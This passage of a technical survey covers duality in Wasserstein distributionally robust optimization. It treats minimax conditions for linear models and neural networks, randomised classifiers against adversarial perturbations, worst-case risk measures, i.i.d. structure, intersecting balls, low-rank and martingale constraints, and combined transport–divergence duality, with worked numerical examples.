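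Choosing the masses well also strengthens the attack. For order 2, an earlier distributional attack that sends each image to one destination reduced the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 46.7%. Optimising the masses over a richer set of candidates from the same attack reduced it further, to 31.4%. Averaged over all models, the new search gave the lowest accuracy in five of the six combinations of data set and order (1 or 2).

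#### Exact duals for the wrong loss

Even an exact solution of the dual may rank models wrongly if the loss is a surrogate for classification error. Le and colleagues prove that, with fixed labels, the worst-case surrogate loss ranks all pairs of models in the same order as worst-case error only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy and the hinge loss do not have this form.

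Suppose there are ten classes, all the data have the same label, and each of two models gives the same prediction at every input, so the attacker cannot change either model's output. The first model gives the true label probability 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51, so it is always wrong and has a cross-entropy of 0.71. The second gives the true label 0.11 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine labels, so it is always right but has a cross-entropy of 2.21.

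They show that such reversals exist for cross-entropy and several other common losses at every radius and order, with one model's robust error at zero and the other's arbitrarily close to 1. The consistency results for two classes do not exclude this, because they concern functions whose surrogate risk approaches the minimum over all functions, and a restricted family may contain no such function. In a comparison of trained CIFAR-10 networks, one of eight had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy under attack than the reference network, for orders 1, 2 and infinity. The more extreme reversals in their experiments used single images chosen for the purpose.

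### Sion's conditions for linear models and networks

Maurice Sion's minimax theorem of 1958 covers a payoff F(θ, P) that the learner minimises over θ and the attacker maximises over P. Both orders of play have the same value under the following conditions:

- both players choose from convex sets, and at least one of the sets is compact;
- F is lower semicontinuous and quasi-convex in θ, meaning that for every t the θ with F(θ, P) ≤ t form a convex set;
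- F is upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave in P, meaning that −F is quasi-convex in P.

The attacker's side of the problem poses little difficulty, because the payoff E_P[f_θ(X)] is linear in P and any mixture of two distributions in a Wasserstein ball is also in the ball. The infinity-Wasserstein ball with a fixed ε is also closed under mixtures, because mixing two transport plans that move no mass farther than ε gives another such plan.

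Linear models satisfy the learner's conditions when ℓ is convex, non-negative and continuous. The loss ℓ(w · x − y) and its expectation are then convex in w. If the weights range over a closed ball, the learner's set is compact, so the attacker's set does not have to be compact. If the expected losses are also finite, the order of play does not affect the value of the game, even when no worst-case distribution exists.

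As a check, suppose that p = 1, the only observation is at 0, and the learner chooses a number θ in [−1, 1] with loss |x − θ|. If the learner moves first, the best choice is θ = 0, which has a worst-case expected loss of ρ. If the attacker moves first, it can put half the mass at ρ and half at −ρ, and then every θ has an expected loss of at least ρ.

The 0-1 loss violates the second condition even for linear classifiers. The weights that classify one data point correctly form a half-space, which is convex, but the weights that make at most one error on two data points form a union of two half-spaces, which is usually not convex.

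For neural networks, convexity fails with almost any loss. Consider a network with two hidden units,

h(x) = v₁ max(0, u₁x) + v₂ max(0, u₂x).

The weights u = v = (1, −1) give h(x) = x. Swapping the two units gives u = v = (−1, 1) and the same function. The average of the two sets of weights is zero, so the averaged network outputs 0 everywhere. If the correct output is x, the averaged network is wrong for every x ≠ 0, even though both original networks are perfect.

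Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, reach the same dividing line for a Wasserstein ball enlarged to allow for sampling error. When the parameter set is compact and the loss meets continuity and growth conditions, they prove that the learner has an optimal first move and the attacker an optimal reply. This pair is called a Stackelberg equilibrium, and the order of play can still matter when one exists. For a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing its choice alone, they also assume that the loss is convex in the parameters. Neural networks can meet the compactness, continuity and growth conditions, but their loss is generally not convex in the parameters.

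### Two flawed classifiers and a coin

Sion's conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so their failure does not prove that a gap exists. A small example with a gap has a single data point at 0, ε = 1, and a learner with two classifiers, one wrong only on negative inputs and the other only on positive inputs.

Both classifiers label the original point correctly, but the attacker can make the first err by moving the point to −1/2 and the second by moving it to 1/2. Each classifier therefore has an adversarial risk of 1. Suppose the learner instead uses the first classifier with probability q and the second otherwise. An attacker who knows q but not the draw can cause an error with probability q by moving the point to −1/2, or with probability 1 − q by moving it to 1/2. The adversarial risk is the larger of these two probabilities, and it reaches its minimum of 1/2 at q = 1/2.

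If the attacker moves first, it should send half the mass to each side. Either classifier then errs on half the mass.

| Learner's choices | Learner moves first | Attacker moves first |
|---|---|---|
| The two classifiers | 1 | 1/2 |
| Mixtures of the two | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All classifiers | 0 | 0 |

Strong duality for a fixed loss holds in every row. The gap in the first row comes entirely from the learner's limited choice.

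#### Mixed equilibria

The same repair works for much larger families. Let the learner choose a probability distribution μ over the parameters θ instead of a single θ. The expected loss is linear in μ, whatever its shape in θ. If the parameter set is a compact metric space and the loss is non-negative and lower semicontinuous in θ, the distributions μ form a compact convex set under weak convergence. Sion's theorem then gives, for finite expected losses,

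min_μ sup_P E_{θ∼μ} E_P[f_θ(X)] = sup_P min_θ E_P[f_θ(X)].

The best mixture guarantees a worst-case loss as low as a learner with a single model could achieve by choosing it after the adversary moves. This holds for networks with bounded weights and a continuous loss. Meunier and colleagues showed in 2021 that the game between a classifier and an adversarial attacker has no duality gap when both may randomise, so approximate equilibria in mixed strategies always exist. They also proposed algorithms for training the mixtures.

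Choosing the probabilities for a mixture of fixed networks is a convex problem, but evaluating the objective requires finding the worst input for the whole mixture, which is no easier than finding it for one network. Attacking the networks one at a time can miss the input that fools most of them at once, which makes the mixture look more robust than it is.

#### Do randomised classifiers help?

Part of the disagreement over randomised classifiers comes from comparing them with different sets of deterministic classifiers. In the example, the learner has only two classifiers, and mixing them halves the risk of either. With two classes and no restriction on the learner, a random threshold always yields a deterministic classifier that does at least as well as the randomised one. The even mixture gives the correct label probability 1 at 0 and 1/2 everywhere else. Any threshold below 1/2 turns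 it into a classifier that predicts the correct label everywhere and has zero risk, but this classifier is not one of the learner's original two. With three or more classes, randomisation can beat every deterministic classifier even without a restriction, as in the triangle example.

The benefit also depends on what the attacker knows and may do. If the attacker sees the outcome of the coin toss, the mixture's risk returns to 1. The minimax value of 1/2 also applies only to a single attempt. If the learner tosses a new coin for every query and the attacker may retry after each failure, the same perturbed input succeeds at least once in ten attempts with probability 1 − 2⁻¹⁰, or about 99.9%.

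For losses that are convex in the predicted probabilities, such as cross-entropy, averaging the models' predictions gives a worst-case loss no higher than drawing a model at random, because by Jensen's inequality the loss of the averaged prediction is at most the average of the models' losses at every input. Suppose that the two classifiers in the example assign probability 0.1 to the correct label where they were wrong and 0.9 elsewhere. Each alone has a worst-case cross-entropy of 2.30. Drawing one at random lowers this to 1.20, and averaging their predictions lowers it to 0.69.

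## Other objectives and additional constraints on the distribution

The dual formula applies to an expectation, which is linear in the distribution P, under a single transport budget, which defines a convex set of distributions. Many applications change the objective or the constraints. For example, an investor may care about the variance of a loss, and an analyst may know that observations are independent or that shifts follow a certain pattern.

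### Risk measures as minima of expectations

Variance is not linear in P. Point masses at two different places each have zero variance, but their mixture does not. Variance is, however, a minimum of expectations:

Var_P(X) = min_α E_P[(X − α)²],

where the best α is the mean. Conditional value-at-risk over the worst share τ of losses is the minimum over α of α + E_P[max(0, X − α)]/τ. The best α is then the threshold above which the worst losses lie.

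Zhang and colleagues treat any objective of the form J(P) = inf_α E_P[f_α(X)]. The attacker chooses P to maximise J, and α responds to P. If the maximisation over P and the minimisation over α can change places, the dual formula applies to each f_α separately and gives

sup { J(P) : T(P̂, P) ≤ ρ } = inf_{λ ≥ 0, α} { λρ + E_P̂[sup_x {f_α(x) − λc(X̂, x)}] }.

Besides the usual assumptions on each f_α, the exchange has three conditions:

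- for every x, f_α(x) is convex and lower semicontinuous in α;
- while α stays in a compact set, f_α(x) has a lower bound that does not depend on x or α;
- one compact set contains a minimising α for every P in the ball.

Sion's theorem then applies even if the ball of distributions is not compact. For variance, the third condition holds because the mean of P lies within the ball's radius of the nominal mean. Without convexity in α, the formula can fail. Suppose α can take only two values, which select the two models in the introduction's example. The smaller of their error probabilities then has a worst case of 1/2, but the formula gives 5/8.

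#### The variance of a portfolio

Let b be a vector of portfolio weights and Z the vector of losses on the assets, so the portfolio loses b · Z. Moving Z by a distance r changes this loss by at most r‖b‖_*, and some direction attains this bound. The problem therefore reduces to one dimension, with radius k = r‖b‖_*.

Let σ be the nominal standard deviation of the portfolio loss. For a fixed α and a ball of order 2, (x − α)² is the earlier quadratic loss with its origin moved to α. Its worst case is therefore (s + k)², where s is the root-mean-square distance of the data from α. The best α is the nominal mean, where s = σ, so

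worst-case variance = (σ + k)², at λ = 1 + σ/k.

If σ = 0.2 and k = 0.05, the variance rises from 0.04 to 0.25² = 0.0625. The multiplier is 5, and the two terms of the dual are 0.0125 and 0.05. The attacker achieves the variance of 0.0625 by increasing every deviation from the mean by a quarter, which moves the points by an average squared distance of 0.05².

Zhang and colleagues derive similar formulas for other risk measures. In the table, "nominal" means the value under P̂, and t > 0 measures aversion to risk.

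| Risk measure | f_α(x) | Worst case over a ball of order p |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | (x − α)² | (σ + k)² for p = 2, infinite for p < 2 |
| Conditional value-at-risk | α + max(0, x − α)/τ | nominal + kτ^(−1/p) |
| Mean absolute deviation from the median | \|x − α\| | nominal + k |
| Entropic risk, (1/t) log E[e^(tX)] | α + (e^(t(x − α)) − 1)/t | infinite for every finite p |

With k = 0.05 and τ = 5%, the conditional value-at-risk rises by 1 for order 1, by 0.22 for order 2, and by 0.05 with a per-point budget. With a per-point budget, the entropic risk also rises by 0.05, and the worst-case variance is min_α E_P̂[(|X̂ − α| + k)²], where X̂ is the nominal portfolio loss. For a normal loss with σ = 0.2, this variance is about 0.0585, less than the 0.0625 for order 2.

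#### Safety constraints and soft budgets

Conditional value-at-risk also appears when the worst-case probability of an unsafe set A must not exceed β. For a ball of order p, the dual turns this requirement into the condition that β times the average of d(X̂, A)^p, taken over the fraction β of the data nearest to A, is at least ρ. This product is the minimum transport cost of placing mass β in A. With observations at 0, 1, 2 and 4, A = [3, ∞), p = 1 and β = 1/2, the nearest half consists of the points 4 and 2, at distances 0 and 1. The product is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, so the constraint holds for ρ ≤ 1/4.

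Another variant lets the attacker exceed the transport budget, with a fixed penalty per unit of excess. Zhang and colleagues show that when the transport cost is a distance, the only change to the dual is an upper limit on λ, equal to that penalty. In the same example with ρ = 1/2, the minimising multiplier is 1/2, so a penalty above 1/2 does not change the value. With a penalty of 1/3, the attacker exceeds the budget, and the value rises from 5/8 to 2/3.

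### Independent and identically distributed samples

Some losses depend on n ≥ 2 independent draws from the same unknown distribution. For instance, the draws may be the disturbances to a control system at successive times. The attacker chooses one P in the ball, and the n draws have the product distribution Pⁿ. These product distributions do not form a convex set. For example, "all draws are 0" and "all draws are 1" are both product distributions, but their equal mixture is not, because it makes the draws perfectly dependent.

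*Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure* (Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues, 2025) replaces this set with larger convex sets. If P is within budget ρ of P̂, and the cost for n draws is the sum of the costs of the individual draws, then Pⁿ is within budget nρ of P̂ⁿ. The ordinary dual over the ball of budget nρ around P̂ⁿ has one multiplier and gives an upper bound.

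The bound can be very loose. Let P̂ put half its mass at −1 and half at 1, let the cost be squared distance, and let the loss on two draws be −x₁x₂. If the draws are independent, the expected loss is −(E_P[X])², so its worst case is 0. The worst case over the larger ball is at least ρ, because the attacker can make the draws dependent.

To tighten the bound, Kharitenko and colleagues add draws that the loss ignores, bringing the total to m, and average the loss over all orderings of the m draws. Neither step changes the value for independent draws. The resulting bounds use a budget of mρ, still have a single multiplier, and never increase with m. In the example, the bound is at most (√ρ + 1)²/(m − 1), which tends to the correct value of 0 as m grows.

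These bounds may not converge to the value of the original problem. By de Finetti's theorem, an infinite sequence whose distribution does not depend on the order of its terms is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences. In the limit, the attacker therefore picks P at random and then draws independently from it. The relaxed problem requires P to satisfy the budget only on average, rather than for every P the attacker might pick, as in the original problem.

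If the expected loss is concave in P, Jensen's inequality shows that randomising P does not help the attacker. For two draws and a symmetric loss ℓ, the expected loss is concave in P when Σ_i Σ_j a_i a_j ℓ(x_i, x_j) ≤ 0 for all points x_i and all numbers a_i that add up to zero. The loss −x₁x₂ satisfies this condition, since the sum is −(Σ_i a_i x_i)². Randomising also does not help if the loss is upper semicontinuous and concave in the draws and the transport cost is convex in the destination. In either case, the bounds converge to the correct value if the loss grows more slowly than the cost.

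Without such conditions the gap can be infinite. If P̂ is a point mass at 0, the cost is squared distance and the loss is x₁x₂², the correct value is ρ^(3/2), but every relaxation gives infinity. Kharitenko and colleagues leave open whether a gap can occur when the ordinary worst case is finite. It can, for example, when each draw is 0 or 1, P̂ is a point mass at 0, the cost is |x̂ − x|, ρ = 1/2, and the loss is 1 if both draws are 1 and 0 otherwise. Independent draws are both 1 with probability at most 1/4, but every relaxation also permits an attack that sets all draws to 1 with probability 1/2 and leaves them all at 0 otherwise, for an expected loss of 1/2.

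The relaxations also become computationally demanding. For concave piecewise linear losses and N observations, the size of the convex programme grows like m^(n+N), so it is practical only for few draws and few observations.

### The intersection of two balls

An analyst with a second, related data set can require P to lie close to both data sets. Selvi and colleagues study this for logistic regression, where the second data set may be synthetic or come from another population. Two Wasserstein balls of order 1 intersect if and only if their budgets sum to at least the distance between their centres.

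The dual has one multiplier per ball. Let x̂_i be the N observations in the first data set and ẑ_j the N′ observations in the second. The dual minimises

λ₁ρ₁ + λ₂ρ₂ + (1/N) Σ_i s_i + (1/N′) Σ_j t_j

subject to f(x) − λ₁c(x̂_i, x) − λ₂c(ẑ_j, x) ≤ s_i + t_j for all i, j and x. The constraints involve pairs of observations because mass at a destination x now has an origin in each data set.

For example, let the first data set be a single point at 0 with ρ₁ = 1/2, and suppose a model errs for x ≤ −1. With this ball alone, the attacker can move half the mass to −1. Now add a second data set, a single point at 1, with ρ₂ = 1. With all mass at 0, the distribution is already at the maximum distance from the second data set, so the attacker must offset any move to −1 by moving an equal mass from 0 to 1. Both moves count towards ρ₁, so at most a quarter of the mass can reach −1. The dual gives the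 same value, 1/4, at λ₁ = λ₂ = 1/2.

The second ball reduces the worst case but makes it harder to compute. With one ball and a large enough λ, inputs stay in place under the logistic loss, but with two distance penalties the worst-case input may differ from both observations. Selvi and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard even with one observation in each data set. They also report a result by Rychener and colleagues that the problem has a tractable convex form when the loss is a maximum of concave functions.

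For the logistic loss, solving a convex problem gives an upper bound. Setting λ₂ = 0 recovers the one-ball problem, which ignores the second data set, so the bound is never larger than that problem's optimal value. In tests with adversarial attacks on ten standard data sets, using synthetic auxiliary data, this method had the lowest average error on every data set.

Selvi and colleagues warn that their method is not asymptotically consistent, because ρ₂ cannot fall below the distance between the true and auxiliary distributions. This is a problem if only the auxiliary sample grows. If the first sample grows too, ρ₁ can shrink to 0, and the intersection shrinks with it.

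### Low-rank perturbations

Some data points are matrices, such as electricity demand by region and hour. In *Distributionally Robust Risk Evaluation with Low-Rank Perturbations*, Zhu, Wu and Xie (2026) restrict the attacker to displacements of the form Z = UCVᵀ. U and V have orthonormal columns and are the same for all observations, while C may vary between observations and may be random. In the electricity example, every displacement then combines a few regional patterns with a few daily profiles.

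If the budget limits the average squared size of Z, the dual has the usual form with a supremum over C:

min_{λ ≥ 0} { λρ + E_P̂[sup_C {f(X̂ + UCVᵀ) − λ‖C‖²}] }.

This is the basic theorem with an infinite transport cost for all other displacements. Zhu and colleagues also consider a budget that bounds the second-moment matrix of Z's entries by a positive definite matrix B. The multiplier is then a positive semidefinite matrix, which can weight each direction differently. For losses that are continuous in Z and grow at most quadratically, they prove strong duality in both cases, and both duals attain their minimum.

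The restriction can understate the worst-case risk. Suppose the loss is linear in Z, and its gradient matrix G has diagonal entries 4 and 3 and zeros elsewhere. With an average squared budget of 0.01, the unrestricted attacker raises the expected loss by 0.1‖G‖ = 0.5, while an attacker who can change only the first diagonal entry raises it by 0.4. For smooth losses and small budgets, Zhu and colleagues prove that the restriction leaves the worst-case expected loss unchanged exactly when every unrestricted worst-case displacement has the form UCVᵀ.

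Under the matrix budget, restricting displacements to the directions that affect the loss may lower the worst case. Suppose Z has two entries and the loss is z₁². Let B have 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere, which allows larger displacements when both entries move together. The unrestricted worst case is 1. If the attacker may change only z₁, the worst case falls to 3/4. If displacements must be multiples of (1, 1/2), the first column of B, the worst case is still 1.

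### Martingale constraints

A martingale constraint requires the mass that leaves each starting point to keep its average position, so that E[X | X̂] = X̂. The attacker may spread observations out but cannot shift them systematically. For squared distance and the loss x², this gives

E[X²] = E[X̂²] + E[(X − X̂)²] ≤ E[X̂²] + ρ.

With observations at 0, 1, 2 and 4 and ρ = 1, the worst case is 6.25 with the constraint and about 10.8 without it. For least-squares regression with a fixed response y, the same calculation adds ρ‖w‖_*² to the average loss. With Euclidean distance, this term is the ridge regression (Tikhonov) penalty, which Li and colleagues connected to martingale constraints.

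There is now one constraint for every starting point, so the dual needs a multiplier ψ(x̂) that is a function. The inner problem becomes

sup_x { f(x) − ψ(x̂)(x − x̂) − λc(x̂, x) }.

For f(x) = x², choosing ψ(x̂) = 2x̂ and λ = 1 makes this supremum equal to x̂², so the dual value is E[X̂²] + ρ, as required. With finitely many starting points, ψ is a finite list of numbers and a Slater condition can establish that the primal and dual values are equal, but with infinitely many, equality can depend on which functions ψ the dual allows.

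### Combining transport with divergence

A divergence ball limits how much the attacker can change the probabilities of the observed points, but the points themselves cannot move. Blanchet and colleagues combined such balls with transport balls by attaching a weight w to every data point. The nominal weight is 1, and the attacker can change both the position v and the weight, as long as the average weight remains 1. The expected loss is E[W f(V)], and a single cost covers both kinds of change, for example

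c = a · w · d(v̂, v) + b(w − 1)², with a, b > 0.

As a tends to infinity, positions become fixed, and the budget limits the average of (W − 1)², which is the chi-squared divergence. As b tends to infinity, weights become fixed, and the constraint becomes an ordinary transport ball. Besides λ, the dual has a multiplier for the average weight. If the weights must average 1 for each value of some observed quantity, a function ψ replaces this multiplier.

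The general duality theorem of Blanchet and colleagues assumes that positions and weights range over a compact set, that the loss is upper semicontinuous and that the cost is lower semicontinuous. Compactness prevents the attacker from placing ever larger weights on ever rarer events. Without it, attacks that violate the constraints by a vanishing amount might have an advantage that does not vanish, and the dual would include that advantage. However, compactness also excludes normally distributed data and bounds the weights from above.

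Blanchet and colleagues conjectured that their theorem fails without compactness, and Chen and Roth (2026), in *Repair-Based Duality for Distributionally Robust Optimization via Conditional-Moment Optimal Transport*, confirmed this with an example. In the example, positions v ≥ 1 cannot move, the weights w must average 1 at every v, the loss is v(w − 1), and the transport cost of changing a weight from 1 to w is (w − 1)². When v has a finite mean but v² has an infinite mean, every permitted attack has an expected loss of 0, but the dual objective is infinite for every bounded multiplier ψ. This is because, for λ > 0, the inner supremum is (v − ψ(v))²/(4λ) wherever v > ψ(v), and its average is infinite. The unbounded multiplier ψ(v) = v would close the duality gap, because the inner supremum is then 0 and the dual objective λρ can be arbitrarily small.

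Chen and Roth replace compactness with several other conditions. Some plan must satisfy the constraints on the weights and have a cost strictly below the budget. Other plans of finite cost must make the conditional average weight too high everywhere, or too low everywhere, so that mixing them in can correct small violations of the constraints. The expected negative part of the loss must be finite under all of these plans. The contribution of large positive losses on rare events must also be uniformly small across all plans that nearly satisfy the constraints. The example violates this last condition. When all the conditions hold, the attacker's problem and its dual have the same value, even for unbounded data and losses. Writing the dual with a separate supremum for each starting point still requires an interchangeability condition.
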